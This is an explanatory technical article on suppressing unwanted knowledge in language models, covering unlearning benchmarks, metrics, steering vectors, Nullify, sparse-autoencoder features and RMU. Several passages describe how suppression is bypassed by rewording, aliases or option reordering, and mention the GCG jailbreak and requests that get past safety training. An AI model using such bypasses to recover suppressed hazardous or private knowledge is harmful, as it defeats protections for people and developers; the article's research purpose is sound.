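# Steering language models away from unwanted knowledge with representation engineering and prompts

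## Suppressing knowledge in a language model: terms and tests

A language model is a program that continues text. It learns many facts from its training text, and sometimes a developer wants to keep one of them out of its answers. The reason may be privacy (European law lets people request the deletion of their personal data), copyright, or concern about dangerous technical knowledge. The field that studies this problem is called machine unlearning.

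Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the biography of an invented author, Tomas Rehak, who was born in Trieste. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small dataset. Later the developer applies an unlearning method to remove the biography, using the question "Where was Tomas Rehak born?" When asked that question again, the model replies that it isn't sure, but when a user asks "What is Tomas Rehak's birthplace?", it answers "Trieste". Not every method fails this way, but when one does, the first reply is very weak evidence that the fact was removed, because it was still in the model.

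### From question to answer

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector to take account of the tokens before it, and the result is the token's hidden state (or activation) at that layer. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta used in many of these tests, has 16 layers. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, often the most likely (greedy decoding), appends it to the text and runs the model again.

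The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed from one query to the next, while the model computes its hidden states afresh each time. That gives a developer three places to step in:

- Change the hidden states while the model runs, for example by adding or subtracting a fixed direction, known as a steering vector.
- Train the weights so that the topic produces different hidden states.
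- Leave the model alone and put instructions or examples in the prompt, which is in-context unlearning.

The first two belong to representation engineering, the general name for reading or changing a model's behaviour through its hidden states. A method that should act on only some queries also needs a gate, a component that detects whether a query concerns the unwanted material.

### Suppression, removal and the model that never saw the data

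The forget set contains the examples whose content the developer wants to suppress. The retain set contains examples on which the model's behaviour should not change. In Rehak's case, the forget set is the questions and answers about him, and the retain set could be those about other authors.

Suppression means keeping a model from stating a piece of knowledge, whether or not the weights still hold it. Removal means changing the model so that nobody can recover the knowledge from it. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort methods by whether their designers intended suppression or removal. They classify training that lowers the probability of the forget set's answers as removal, and prompts, trained refusals and redirected hidden states as suppression. They also warn that recent findings suggest many methods meant to remove knowledge only suppress it in practice.

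How much this matters depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues think data protection law may require removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may only need to change the outputs. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) regard the prompt-based approach as prompt engineering that gives no real privacy.

Researchers aim to match a reference model trained on everything except the forget set. The target score is usually above zero because a model can sometimes guess correctly about things it never learned. For example, a model with no knowledge of Rehak might guess Prague from his surname. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 33.1 out of 100 for a reference model answering questions about news articles it had never seen. A method that lowers that score to zero has suppressed too much, and the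 unusually low score is itself a sign that the model had learned the material.

Ren and colleagues write the aim as a minimisation. Let p\* be the reference model's output distribution, the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, and let D be any measure of distance between two such distributions. Unlearning then means finding

p_u = the distribution p, among those the method can reach, with the smallest D(p, p\*).

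This definition covers only outputs, so a model with the fact fully intact in its weights could satisfy it, as long as something masked the fact on every query. Matching the reference model on a set of test questions is therefore evidence of suppression on those questions. Evidence of removal has to come from attempts to recover the knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) includes two such attempts in its test suite. One is quantization, which rounds the weights to lower precision and shouldn't bring back a fact that has been removed. The other is relearning, which trains the model briefly on the forget set to see whether it regains the knowledge faster than the reference model learns it.

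### Kinds of rewording

A paraphrase changes the wording of a question but keeps its meaning, answer and type. Each of the other kinds of rewording also changes something besides the wording.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Original question | Where was Tomas Rehak born? |
| Paraphrase | What is Tomas Rehak's birthplace? |
| Changed question format | Tomas Rehak was born in: (a) Ghent, (b) Trieste, (c) Split, (d) Cádiz |
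| Translation | Wo wurde Tomas Rehak geboren? |
| Alias | Where was T. R. Almond born? (Almond is Rehak's pen name) |
| Linked fact | Which sea borders the city where Tomas Rehak was born? |

These tests target different parts of a method. The alias removes the name that a gate might look for. The answer to the linked-fact question is "the Adriatic", so a filter that scans the output for "Trieste" finds nothing to block. A method can pass one test and fail another, so a claim that it is "robust to rewording" means little unless the reader knows which kind of rewording its designers tried.

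### The benchmarks

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is the benchmark that comes up most often, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the field's de facto testbed. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in total, from seed details such as birthplace, birth year, genre and the parents' jobs. Because the authors don't exist, a model could only have learned about them from fine-tuning. The reference model also takes little compute to make, since it is a second copy fine-tuned without the forget set. The three standard forget sets cover 2, 10 and 20 authors (40, 200 and 400 questions), which is 1%, 5% and 10% of the data.

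Dorna and colleagues point out that TOFU's evaluation reuses the questions from training, so a good standard score leaves the second question about Rehak untested. They therefore switched to paraphrased questions. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, also added a test with questions paraphrased by a GPT model.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions stand in for hazardous knowledge, on the assumption that a model that can't answer them would be less useful to someone planning harm. Researchers try to suppress knowledge that an ordinary released model already has, which is closer to real use than planting the knowledge first. However, they have no reference model for comparison, because retraining from scratch without the relevant material would cost far too much.

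MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. It tests whether the model reproduces passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about their content, and whether an attacker can tell that the text was in the training data (a membership inference attack). PISTOL consists of synthetic contracts. Dorna and colleagues describe it as extending TOFU's design with relationships between entities, so that researchers can study whether well-connected facts are harder to suppress than isolated ones.

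Most published tests of suppression use small forget sets and open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Choi and colleagues (2026) ran their main TOFU experiments on a 1-billion-parameter model and used 7-billion-parameter models for WMDP and MUSE. Researchers have mostly not tested whether such results carry over to the far larger commercial systems.

### Measures of what the model writes

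ROUGE-L recall measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer. It is the length of the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, gaps allowed, divided by the length of the correct answer. It is easy to compute, but a wrong answer can score high. One correct answer in TOFU reads "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." If a model writes "Romance" instead of the last two words, the answer is wrong, but eight of the ten words still match, for a score of 0.8. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a model can score well above zero without knowing the answers. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU before any training on the authors and 0.98 after fine-tuning.

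Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct option the highest probability. With four options, guessing gets 25%, so researchers treat a result near 25% as successful suppression. The usable range can be narrow. In Turani and colleagues' test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, a 7-billion-parameter model started at 43.1%, only 18 points above chance. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that this scoring does not measure what the model writes. A model trained to refuse may still rank the right option first, and a model that scores well on general knowledge may give badly degraded free-form answers. The paper recommends adding open-ended questions on both the forget set and everything else.

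Refusal rate is the share of forget-set questions that the model declines to answer. Evaluators can count refusals by matching replies against a list of phrases (TOFU supplies 100, including "I'm not sure") or by having another model judge, and the two counts can differ. A high rate is also a slightly odd goal, because a reference model fine-tuned only on answered questions about other authors will tend to make up a birthplace for Rehak, so a refusal shows that the developer has treated him specially.

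Model utility measures how well the model still works outside the suppressed knowledge. TOFU computes the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE and the truth ratio (explained below) on three sets of questions: the retain set, real authors and general facts about the world. It combines the nine scores by harmonic mean, which a single low score reduces much more than it would the ordinary average. With eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.31.

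### Measures of what the model finds likely

The truth ratio ignores the model's reply and looks at probabilities. For each question, TOFU has one true answer in new wording and five false answers built on the same template. The ratio is

R = average of P(false answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(true answer | question)^(1/length),

where length is the number of tokens, so that long answers don't lose out. A model that favours the truth has a ratio near 0, and one with no preference has a ratio near 1. The new wording here applies to the answer. The question stays as it was, so the truth ratio is no test of a reworded query. Readers should also check which way round a paper defines it, because Dorna and colleagues use P(true) ÷ (P(true) + P(false)), which rises with knowledge.

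The truth ratio takes more work than ROUGE, but it seems to be better at detecting whether a model knows the target facts. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 small models with those facts and 30 without, then tested how well each measure distinguished the two groups. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the truth ratio scored 0.95 and ROUGE scored 0.79. They tested only one model size and one dataset.

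Forget quality compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the reference model's. Evaluators compute the ratio on both models for every forget-set question and plot each model's values as a cumulative curve. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves and gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of values came from the same distribution. A high p-value is better here, and by convention anything above 0.05 passes.

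The test is easier to pass on a small forget set. By the formula in TOFU's appendix, the smallest gap that fails at 0.05 is about 0.30 with 40 questions and 0.14 with 200. A model can therefore differ quite a lot from the reference on the 1% set and still pass, and p-values from different set sizes aren't comparable. Maini and colleagues also caution that a model that outputs gibberish may give true and false answers equally tiny probabilities and so score high on forget quality, which is why they pair it with model utility. None of the four weight-changing methods they tried scored above 0.05 on the 1% set, and the models that scored well on the larger sets had become unusable.

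The memorization score, "Mem", has a confusing name, because it rises as the model forgets. Dorna and colleagues build it from four measures of knowledge, subtract each from 1 and take the harmonic mean:

- exact memorization: the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true answer up to that point
- extraction strength: the share of the answer that the model can complete by itself from the shortest sufficient opening
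- the probability of the true answer in new wording
- their version of the truth ratio

A Mem score of 1 isn't the goal either. Turani and colleagues found that reference models built on Llama scored between 0.61 and 0.65. The reference model in Dorna and colleagues' comparison scored 0.31, so Mem values from different papers shouldn't be ranked together.

### A refusal with the answer behind it

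Suppose a developer adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model not to discuss Rehak, and each word of "Tomas Rehak was born in Trieste" is one token. The probabilities here are made up, but the measures are calculated as they would be for real ones. Without the instruction, the model gives each of the six words a probability of 0.95, given the words before it. With the instruction, the most likely first word is "I'm", at 0.6, and "Tomas" drops to 0.3. Greedy decoding picks "I'm" and the reply becomes "I'm not sure." The refusal rate on this question is 100% and ROUGE is zero.

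Once "Tomas" is in place, the remaining five words still have a probability of 0.95 each, so the whole true answer has a probability of 0.3 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.23. If the software samples words in proportion to their probabilities, as many chat products do, roughly one reply in four will be the true answer. Adjusted for length, the probability has fallen only from 0.95 to 0.78. The truth ratio hasn't changed, because a false answer such as "Tomas Rehak was born in Ghent" begins with the same unlikely word, and the drop in that word's probability cancels out. Mem rises from 0 to about 0.2.

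Turani and colleagues ran a similar test on a 1-billion-parameter model, using a gate that added a refusal instruction to matching queries. On TOFU's 1% forget set, Mem was 0.13 with the instruction, compared with 0.07 before any intervention and 0.62 for the reference model. Using the same gate to change the hidden states instead raised Mem to 0.68. They explain the low score under the instruction much as above, saying that the instruction leaves the answer likely. The evidence for this is not clean, though, because ROUGE under the refusal instruction was still 0.80. A model that mostly refused could not score that high, so in many cases the instruction seems to have failed even to stop the answer from appearing.

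## Adding a direction to the model's hidden states

In Turani and colleagues' comparison, changing the hidden states brought the model closer to the reference than a refusal instruction did. The simplest way to change them is to add a steering vector while the model reads a question. Adding a vector can only suppress a fact, because anyone who can run the model without the vector gets the original answers back.

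### Where the idea came from

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The developer runs the model on each prompt, records the hidden states at one layer and subtracts the second set from the first to get a steering vector. When a user sends a prompt, the software multiplies this vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the hidden states at the same layer. The remaining layers run as usual. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, a model that had completed "I hate you because" with an insult produced a declaration of love instead. Unlearning researchers also cite *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) as a source for the technique.

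Steering can work very well on broad topics. A vector made from a prompt about weddings raised the share of GPT-2-XL's outputs that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. The effect varied by layer, growing up to layer 6 and then declining. Steering can also make the text worse. When Turner and colleagues steered OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, away from toxic language, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

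Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the wider approach in *Representation Engineering*. They divide it into reading, or finding the pattern in the hidden states associated with a concept such as honesty, and control, or altering that pattern to change what the model does. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) keeps the same two steps and finds the pattern by comparing pairs of contrasting inputs.

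All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. If it does, adding a vector along that direction changes the concept by about the same amount whatever else the state encodes, so one "Love" minus "Hate" vector should work on a sentence about cats and on one about taxes. Some support for this predates large language models. Simple arithmetic on word vectors solves some analogies, and in image generators a single direction can add a smile to different faces. The assumption is easier to accept for tone or topic than for a single fact, such as Rehak's birthplace. Most of the methods below avoid that difficulty by using a broader contrast, such as answering a question versus declining to.

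### Computing and applying the direction

Two prompts usually differ in several ways besides the intended one, and a vector made from a single pair includes all of those differences. Averaging over many examples reduces this noise. The resulting method, difference-in-means steering, has four steps:

1. Choose two sets of inputs that differ in the behaviour to be changed.
2. Run the model on both and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The last token of the prompt is a common choice, because its state takes account of the whole question.
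3. Average each set and subtract one average from the other.
4. When a query arrives, multiply the difference by a strength and add it to the query's hidden states at the chosen layer.

If r is the direction, h the query's hidden state and α the strength, then

r = average answering state − average abstaining state,

new h = h + αr.

A negative α moves the state away from answering.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose a model's average state is (4, 1) when it answers questions about Rehak and (1, 2) when it says that it doesn't know. The direction is (4, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, −1). A user asks where Rehak was born, and the state is (5, 1). With a strength of −0.8, the software adds −0.8 × (3, −1) = (−2.4, 0.8), and the state becomes (2.6, 1.8).

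The query started 1 unit from the answering average and about 4.1 from the abstaining average. It is now about 1.6 from each, so it isn't obvious what the model will say. A strength of −1 would move it to (2, 2), which is clearly closer to abstaining. A strength of −2 would move it to (−1, 3), past the abstaining average and possibly into a region that the later layers rarely receive in normal use. Developers therefore have to find the strength by trial and error.

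Researchers also have to decide which examples to contrast. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (Orsingher, De Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that subtracts the average retain-set state from the average forget-set state. Moving a query's hidden state against that direction makes it look more like a question about somebody else, so the model should give a wrong answer. *MLLMEraser* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which works with models that take both images and text, finds a direction towards refusal without using the forget set. It compares harmful requests that the model refuses with requests that get past its safety training.

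A fixed vector shifts the hidden state of every query it is added to, whatever contrast it was computed from. If a question about a different author has the state (0, 1), adding the same vector moves it to (−2.4, 1.8), and the model may stop answering that question too. GUARD-IT addresses this with a separate gate that selects which queries to steer before the vector is applied. The alternative is to build that selection into the vector itself.

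### Nullify

*Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the fixed vector with a matrix M that computes a different vector for each query. M should return the full direction r for a forget-set query and zero for a retain-set query.

To find r, they run the model on each forget-set question twice, once followed by its true answer and once by a stock "I don't know" reply. They record the hidden state at the last token each time, average the states in each group, and subtract one average from the other. All forget-set questions share this one direction, so it contains nothing specific to Trieste.

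M is the product of two matrices, M = ΔP. The software applies P first, and its job is to protect the retain set. Zhai and colleagues collect the last-token states of the retain-set questions and some general prompts as the columns of a matrix H. They then find the directions in which these states are strongest, and P deletes them. Formally,

P = VVᵀ,

where the columns of V are the eigenvectors of HHᵀ with the smallest eigenvalues. They keep 75% of the directions. For Llama-2-7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, that means deleting 1,024 and keeping 3,072. A retain-set state should have almost nothing left after this step, and a matrix multiplied by zero gives zero, so Δ can't move it.

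Δ then has to turn what is left of each forget-set state into r. Zhai and colleagues choose it by least squares, minimising

‖ΔPF − R‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²,

where F holds the forget-set states and every column of R is a copy of r. The first term measures how far the outputs are from r. The second penalises large entries, so that the matrix doesn't react violently to small differences between queries. A formula gives the solution directly, without any training.

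In the two-dimensional example, suppose the only retain-set state is (0, 1), the question about the other author. It lies entirely along the second coordinate, so P deletes that coordinate and keeps the first. P therefore maps the retain state to (0, 0), M returns (0, 0), and the question stays at (0, 1) after steering. P maps the question about Rehak from (5, 1) to (5, 0). Without the penalty, Δ has to map (5, 0) to (3, −1), which it does by multiplying the first coordinate by (0.6, −0.2). At a strength of −0.8, the question about Rehak again ends at (2.6, 1.8).

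A query that was in neither set might have the state (1, 3). P leaves (1, 0), M returns (0.6, −0.2), and the query moves to (0.52, 3.16). If the query is harmless, this small push may slightly change its answer. If it is a reworded question about Rehak, the push may be too weak to suppress the answer.

Zhai and colleagues' correction is only approximately zero on retain queries, though they say it vanishes "by construction". P keeps a fixed 75% of the directions even if the retain-set states have some component in them, and the construction guarantees nothing for questions that differ from the ones used to build P.

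For each query, the software computes the correction once, from the last token of the prompt, and adds it to the hidden states of every prompt token at ten layers between the 8th and the 19th. The model reuses those altered states as it writes, so generation needs no further steering. Preparing and evaluating one configuration took 5.2 minutes on a single GPU, compared with 27.4 minutes for SimNPO, one of the stronger weight-training methods, and about 300 for retraining.

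MLLMEraser, by Ding and colleagues, combined a projector with a least-squares fit a year before Zhai and colleagues did, also without changing the weights. Zhai and colleagues describe their method as the first unlearning method to avoid both training and weight changes while protecting utility in a principled way. That claim looks doubtful given MLLMEraser, although MLLMEraser does use gradients to prepare its images.

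### How well Nullify works

The main test used Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU's 5% and 10% forget sets. The table gives forget quality (FQ) and model utility (MU). Gradient ascent trains the model to make the forget-set answers less likely, and gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. "I don't know" training teaches the model to decline to answer. NPO and SimNPO treat the forget-set answers as responses to avoid, and LUNAR trains a small add-on that redirects hidden states.

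| Method | FQ, 5% | MU, 5% | FQ, 10% | MU, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Reference model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | <0.01 | 0.00 | <0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | <0.01 | 0.56 | <0.01 | 0.54 |
| "I don't know" training | <0.01 | 0.57 | <0.01 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
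| LUNAR | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Nullify | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Zhai and colleagues ran LUNAR and Nullify themselves and copied the other rows from the paper that introduced SimNPO.

The paper presents the 10% result as a clear win for Nullify, but NPO, SimNPO, LUNAR and Nullify all comfortably pass the 0.05 threshold, so the order among them means little. Nullify's score also varies a lot with its settings. On the 5% set, with the best strength chosen for each λ, it was 0.63 with λ at 5, 0.97 at 10 and 0.55 at 30, and the headline figure is the best of these. Most of the settings tested still pass, so the method doesn't depend on one lucky choice, but a lead of about 0.1 over another method isn't strong evidence that it's better.

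Nullify did better on utility, matching the original model's 0.62 on both forget sets, whereas most of the other methods lost some. However, the probability that the model gave to correct retain-set answers fell from 0.99 to 0.86 on the 5% set and 0.88 on the 10% set. This drop barely affects model utility, because utility is a harmonic mean and depends mostly on its lowest scores, several of which are below 0.5. The loss was clearer on Qwen3-8B, the only other model tested on TOFU, where retain-set ROUGE fell from 1.00 to 0.80. Forget quality on that model was 0.64.

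In a separate test using forget-set questions without any rewording, 25% of Nullify's replies still contained the correct answer, compared with 98% for the original model and 9% for the reference.

On the news articles in MUSE, Nullify reduced the score for answering questions about the forget set from 0.63 to 0.27, slightly overshooting the reference model's 0.33. The retain-set score fell only from 0.54 to 0.51. On MUSE's membership inference test, where 0 matches the reference model, Nullify scored −5, the original model −99 and SimNPO 73. This is probably Nullify's most impressive result, since the next closest method, gradient ascent, was 20 points from 0 and had ruined the model. Zhai and colleagues conclude that Nullify "removes the target knowledge to a Retrain-like degree", but they acknowledge in their limitations section that it only suppresses memorised answers, and only while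 the operator is running.

They also tested which parts of the method matter, using the 5% set. Without the projector, utility was only 0.36 at the gentlest strength they report and 0.01 at half the normal strength, so the projector is clearly essential. The direction seems to matter less. When they replaced r with a random vector of the same length, forget quality fell from 0.97 to 0.47 and utility from 0.62 to 0.60. They read this as evidence that the "I don't know" contrast carries the signal for forgetting. But 0.47 still easily passes the benchmark's main test, so pushing the forget-set queries in an arbitrary direction was enough. The contrast may matter more for what the model says instead. With r, the model replied to questions about one invented author that the information wasn't provided, which reads better than a random error.

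### Suppressing sparse-autoencoder features

Difference-in-means steering needs someone to choose the contrast. A sparse autoencoder offers a ready-made list of directions instead. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions and each f is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features on any given token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total feature strength, which keeps the number of active features low. Many of the features turn out to be interpretable, in that they become active on text about one recognisable topic.

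This suggests suppressing a topic by finding its features and turning them down. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters each, using WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. To make sure they were testing knowledge the model already had, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for the first model. To choose features, they discarded those active on more than about 1% of ordinary text and ranked the rest by how often they were active on hazardous biology text.

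Their case study tested a feature for evolution and natural selection on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to zero left the probability of the correct option above 0.99, and setting it to −5 made little difference. The model switched firmly to a wrong option only at around −18 to −20. The feature's highest natural value on the WMDP text was about 11, so this intervention went well beyond turning the feature off.

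In practice, the method is another form of steering. If a feature has strength 3 on some token and the software sets it to −20, the hidden state changes by −23 times the feature's direction. If the feature is inactive, the software leaves the state alone, so the feature also serves as a crude test of when to steer. Farrell and colleagues don't establish why setting the feature to zero was not enough, but other features may carry much of the same information. The researchers also tried multiplying the feature by a negative number, which gave similar suppression but more side effects than a fixed negative value.

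Reordering the answer options sometimes undid the suppression. The model answered the bat question wrong in 19 of the 24 possible orders, and for other questions and features the number ranged from 2 to 24. To suppress more of the questions, Farrell and colleagues had to change 10 to 20 features at once. This achieved about as much suppression as RMU, which trains the model's weights to disrupt its hidden states on hazardous text. Changing features did more damage to performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions than RMU did, but less to the prediction of ordinary web text. They judged that feature suppression would need better autoencoders or a better way of intervening before it could compete with RMU.

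They also checked whether the feature's direction mattered or whether any large disturbance would do. Using random features' directions made suppression much weaker on one Gemma model but made no difference on the other. Together with the random-vector result from Nullify, this suggests that a method can score well just by disrupting the model on the right queries, which is a reason to be careful with the claim that such methods find and switch off a piece of knowledge.

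Later work is more favourable, though some of it changes the method. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that an altered rule for setting the features preserves harmless knowledge better than RMU or Farrell and colleagues' procedure. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) also argues for the approach. In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) use features only to detect when the model is writing about a forbidden topic, without turning them down. They then make the model reply "I don't know".

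Li and colleagues' method cut accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from about 32% to 0% on two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, while accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points. Zero is far below chance because a reply of "I don't know" never counts as correct. Such replies also hurt the method on TOFU, where its forget quality was only 0.0001. The TOFU test was weak, though, because the model had barely learned the authors it was meant to forget. Its ROUGE score on the forget set was 0.37 before any intervention, and the reference model's was 0.34.

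### Why large forget sets are a problem

Orsingher and colleagues point out a limit of steering with the difference between the average hidden states on the forget set and the retain set. As the forget set grows, its average approaches the average over all the data. The retain-set average is also close to that overall average, so the difference shrinks and no longer gives a meaningful direction.

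For example, four authors might have average states (6, 1), (0, 1), (3, 4) and (3, −2), in a dataset whose overall average is (3, 1). If the developer wants to suppress only the first author, the difference from the overall average is (3, 0), which points toward that author's average state. If the developer wants to suppress all four, their average is (3, 1) and the difference is (0, 0). The software then has nothing to subtract, even though the authors are as distinct as before.

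Real data won't cancel so neatly, but averaging still shrinks the vector. If authors typically lie at a distance s from the overall average, in unrelated directions, the average of n randomly chosen authors lies roughly s/√n away. That is 0.7s for 2 authors and 0.22s for 20, the sizes of TOFU's smallest and largest standard forget sets. Increasing the strength makes the vector longer but doesn't change its direction, so it still doesn't point toward most of the authors it should affect.

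Orsingher and colleagues argue this but don't report an experiment that tests it. The argument should apply most strongly to forget sets of unrelated people. If all the examples concern one subject, such as biosecurity, the average keeps what they have in common, however many there are.

That can cause a different problem when the forget set is unbalanced. If most deletion requests come from wealthy older people, the average mostly encodes wealth and old age. Orsingher and colleagues found signs of this when they used steering vectors to train a 7-billion-parameter image-and-text model to forget invented people, all of them men with right-wing views. With the plain vectors, the trained model's chance of predicting right-wing views for people it had never seen differed by 23 percentage points between men and everyone else. When they first removed the directions that examples in the forget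 set shared most, the gap fell below 0.2 points.

Nullify's direction doesn't have the same weakness, because it comes from comparing answering with abstaining rather than one group of people with another. A large forget set would more likely cause problems for the projector. The more varied the forget-set queries are, the harder it should be to find directions that they use and the retain set doesn't. Nullify's lower forget quality on the 10% set isn't evidence of this, because the two p-values aren't comparable, and Zhai and colleagues tested no forget set larger than 20 authors.

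Orsingher and colleagues address this limit by computing a separate vector for each person. They add these vectors to retain-set hidden states during training, which stores the change in the weights, so the finished model needs no steering.

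## Training the model to redirect its own representations

The methods in this section train the model until text about the unwanted topic produces altered hidden states by itself. The change is stored in the weights, as Orsingher and colleagues did, so the model keeps its size and speed and has no added component that a user could switch off. Storing the change this way matters most when a developer publishes a model for download.

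This method also has no separate gate to detect the unwanted topic. The trained layers must produce altered states for that topic and the usual states for everything else, and they learn the boundary only from the examples in the forget and retain sets. They can therefore alter the states for harmless text too.

### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

The team behind WMDP designed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) to suppress a whole field of hazardous knowledge from a limited sample of text. The first version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes a forerunner that pushed hidden states toward those of a novice. To find the direction, the team compared the model's states on prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* replaced this method with RMU, which uses a random direction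 instead. Training has five steps:

1. Draw a random vector u, with each entry between 0 and 1, and scale it to length 1.
2. Choose a layer and a scale c. The target state for every forget-set text is cu.
3. Run the model on forget-set text and measure the squared distance between its state at that layer and cu. This is the forget loss.
4. Run the model and a frozen copy of the original on ordinary text, and measure the squared distance between their states. This is the retain loss.
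5. Multiply the retain loss by a weight α, add the forget loss, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

As a formula, with h for the state in the model under training and h₀ for the state in the frozen copy,

loss = average of ‖h(forget text) − cu‖² + α × average of ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖².

A common setup has c at 6.5, α at 1,200 and 500 training steps. Only the chosen layer and the two before it change.

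To continue the two-number example, suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). The question about Rehak's birthplace has the state (5, 1), which gives a forget loss of 1² + 7² = 50. An update that moved this state onto the target would reduce the forget loss to 0. But if it also moved the other author's question from (0, 1) to (0.2, 1.2), the retain loss would be 0.08 × 1,200 = 96, and the total loss would rise from 50 to 96. If the other question moved only to (0.1, 1.1), the retain loss would be only 24 and the total would fall, so training would favour that update.

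Every forget-set text has the same target, so a question about Rehak's parents should also end up at (6, 8). The vector must also stay fixed throughout training. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond forgetting*, using a close variant of RMU on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. With a fixed vector, average accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new vector at each step, it fell only to 53.1%, probably because updates in different directions cancelled out.

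The WMDP team didn't train on the benchmark's questions. Their forget set was biology papers and passages from GitHub, and their retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing for the retain set, but the earlier method worked better without them. The team suggests that retain text too close to the forget topic teaches the model the unwanted knowledge again. With only WikiText, however, the retain loss does little to protect the model's knowledge of harmless biology.

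The team also trained simple classifiers to pick the correct answer from the forerunner model's hidden states. These did only slightly better than chance, so the team concluded that the method doesn't merely hide the information. That conclusion seems too strong, because the classifiers could read only the hidden states, which the training had deliberately changed, and so didn't test what information remained in the weights.

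### Why a random target produces bad answers

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), Dang, Pham and colleagues start from an idealised case in which training has fully succeeded. At the chosen layer, every token of a forget-set text then has the state cu plus a small error ε, so the state contains almost nothing about the question. The remaining layers turn it into logits, the raw scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. For a small error,

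logits ≈ W(g(cu) + Jε),

where g stands for the remaining layers, J describes how their output changes near cu, and W converts the result into scores. The first term is the same for every question. The second depends on the error, which they treat as random noise. They argue that the model should therefore have little confidence in any token and produce wrong or meaningless text.

To check this, they had Zephyr-7B write 30 tokens in response to each of 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest logit each time. The highest logits were generally lower after RMU, as they expected. This is only partial support, because probabilities depend on the gaps between logits. If every logit fell by the same amount, the model would be just as confident. They acknowledge that the remaining layers are too complicated to analyze completely.

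The same account could explain why RMU models resist GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. GCG uses gradients to estimate which tokens would make the harmful answer more likely. If the hidden state stays near cu whatever the attacker appends, those gradients are too close to zero to guide the search. This explanation doesn't apply to prompts that fail to trigger the redirection.

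### Choosing the layer and the scale

A larger c makes the redirection stronger. When Dang, Pham and colleagues applied RMU at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B with c at 5 or 10, most forget-set states pointed almost exactly along u. Larger values also reduced WMDP accuracy faster but did more damage to general knowledge, as measured by MMLU.

A scale that works at one layer may fail at another. With the scale c fixed at 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. At the early layers, forget-set states started shorter than 6.5, and training lengthened them toward the target. At the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, training hardly changed their length, and the forget loss did not settle at a low value. The reason is unclear, since shortening a long state toward the target also lowers the loss. Later layers were also less sensitive to noise, so disrupting the answer there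 probably requires a larger change to the states.

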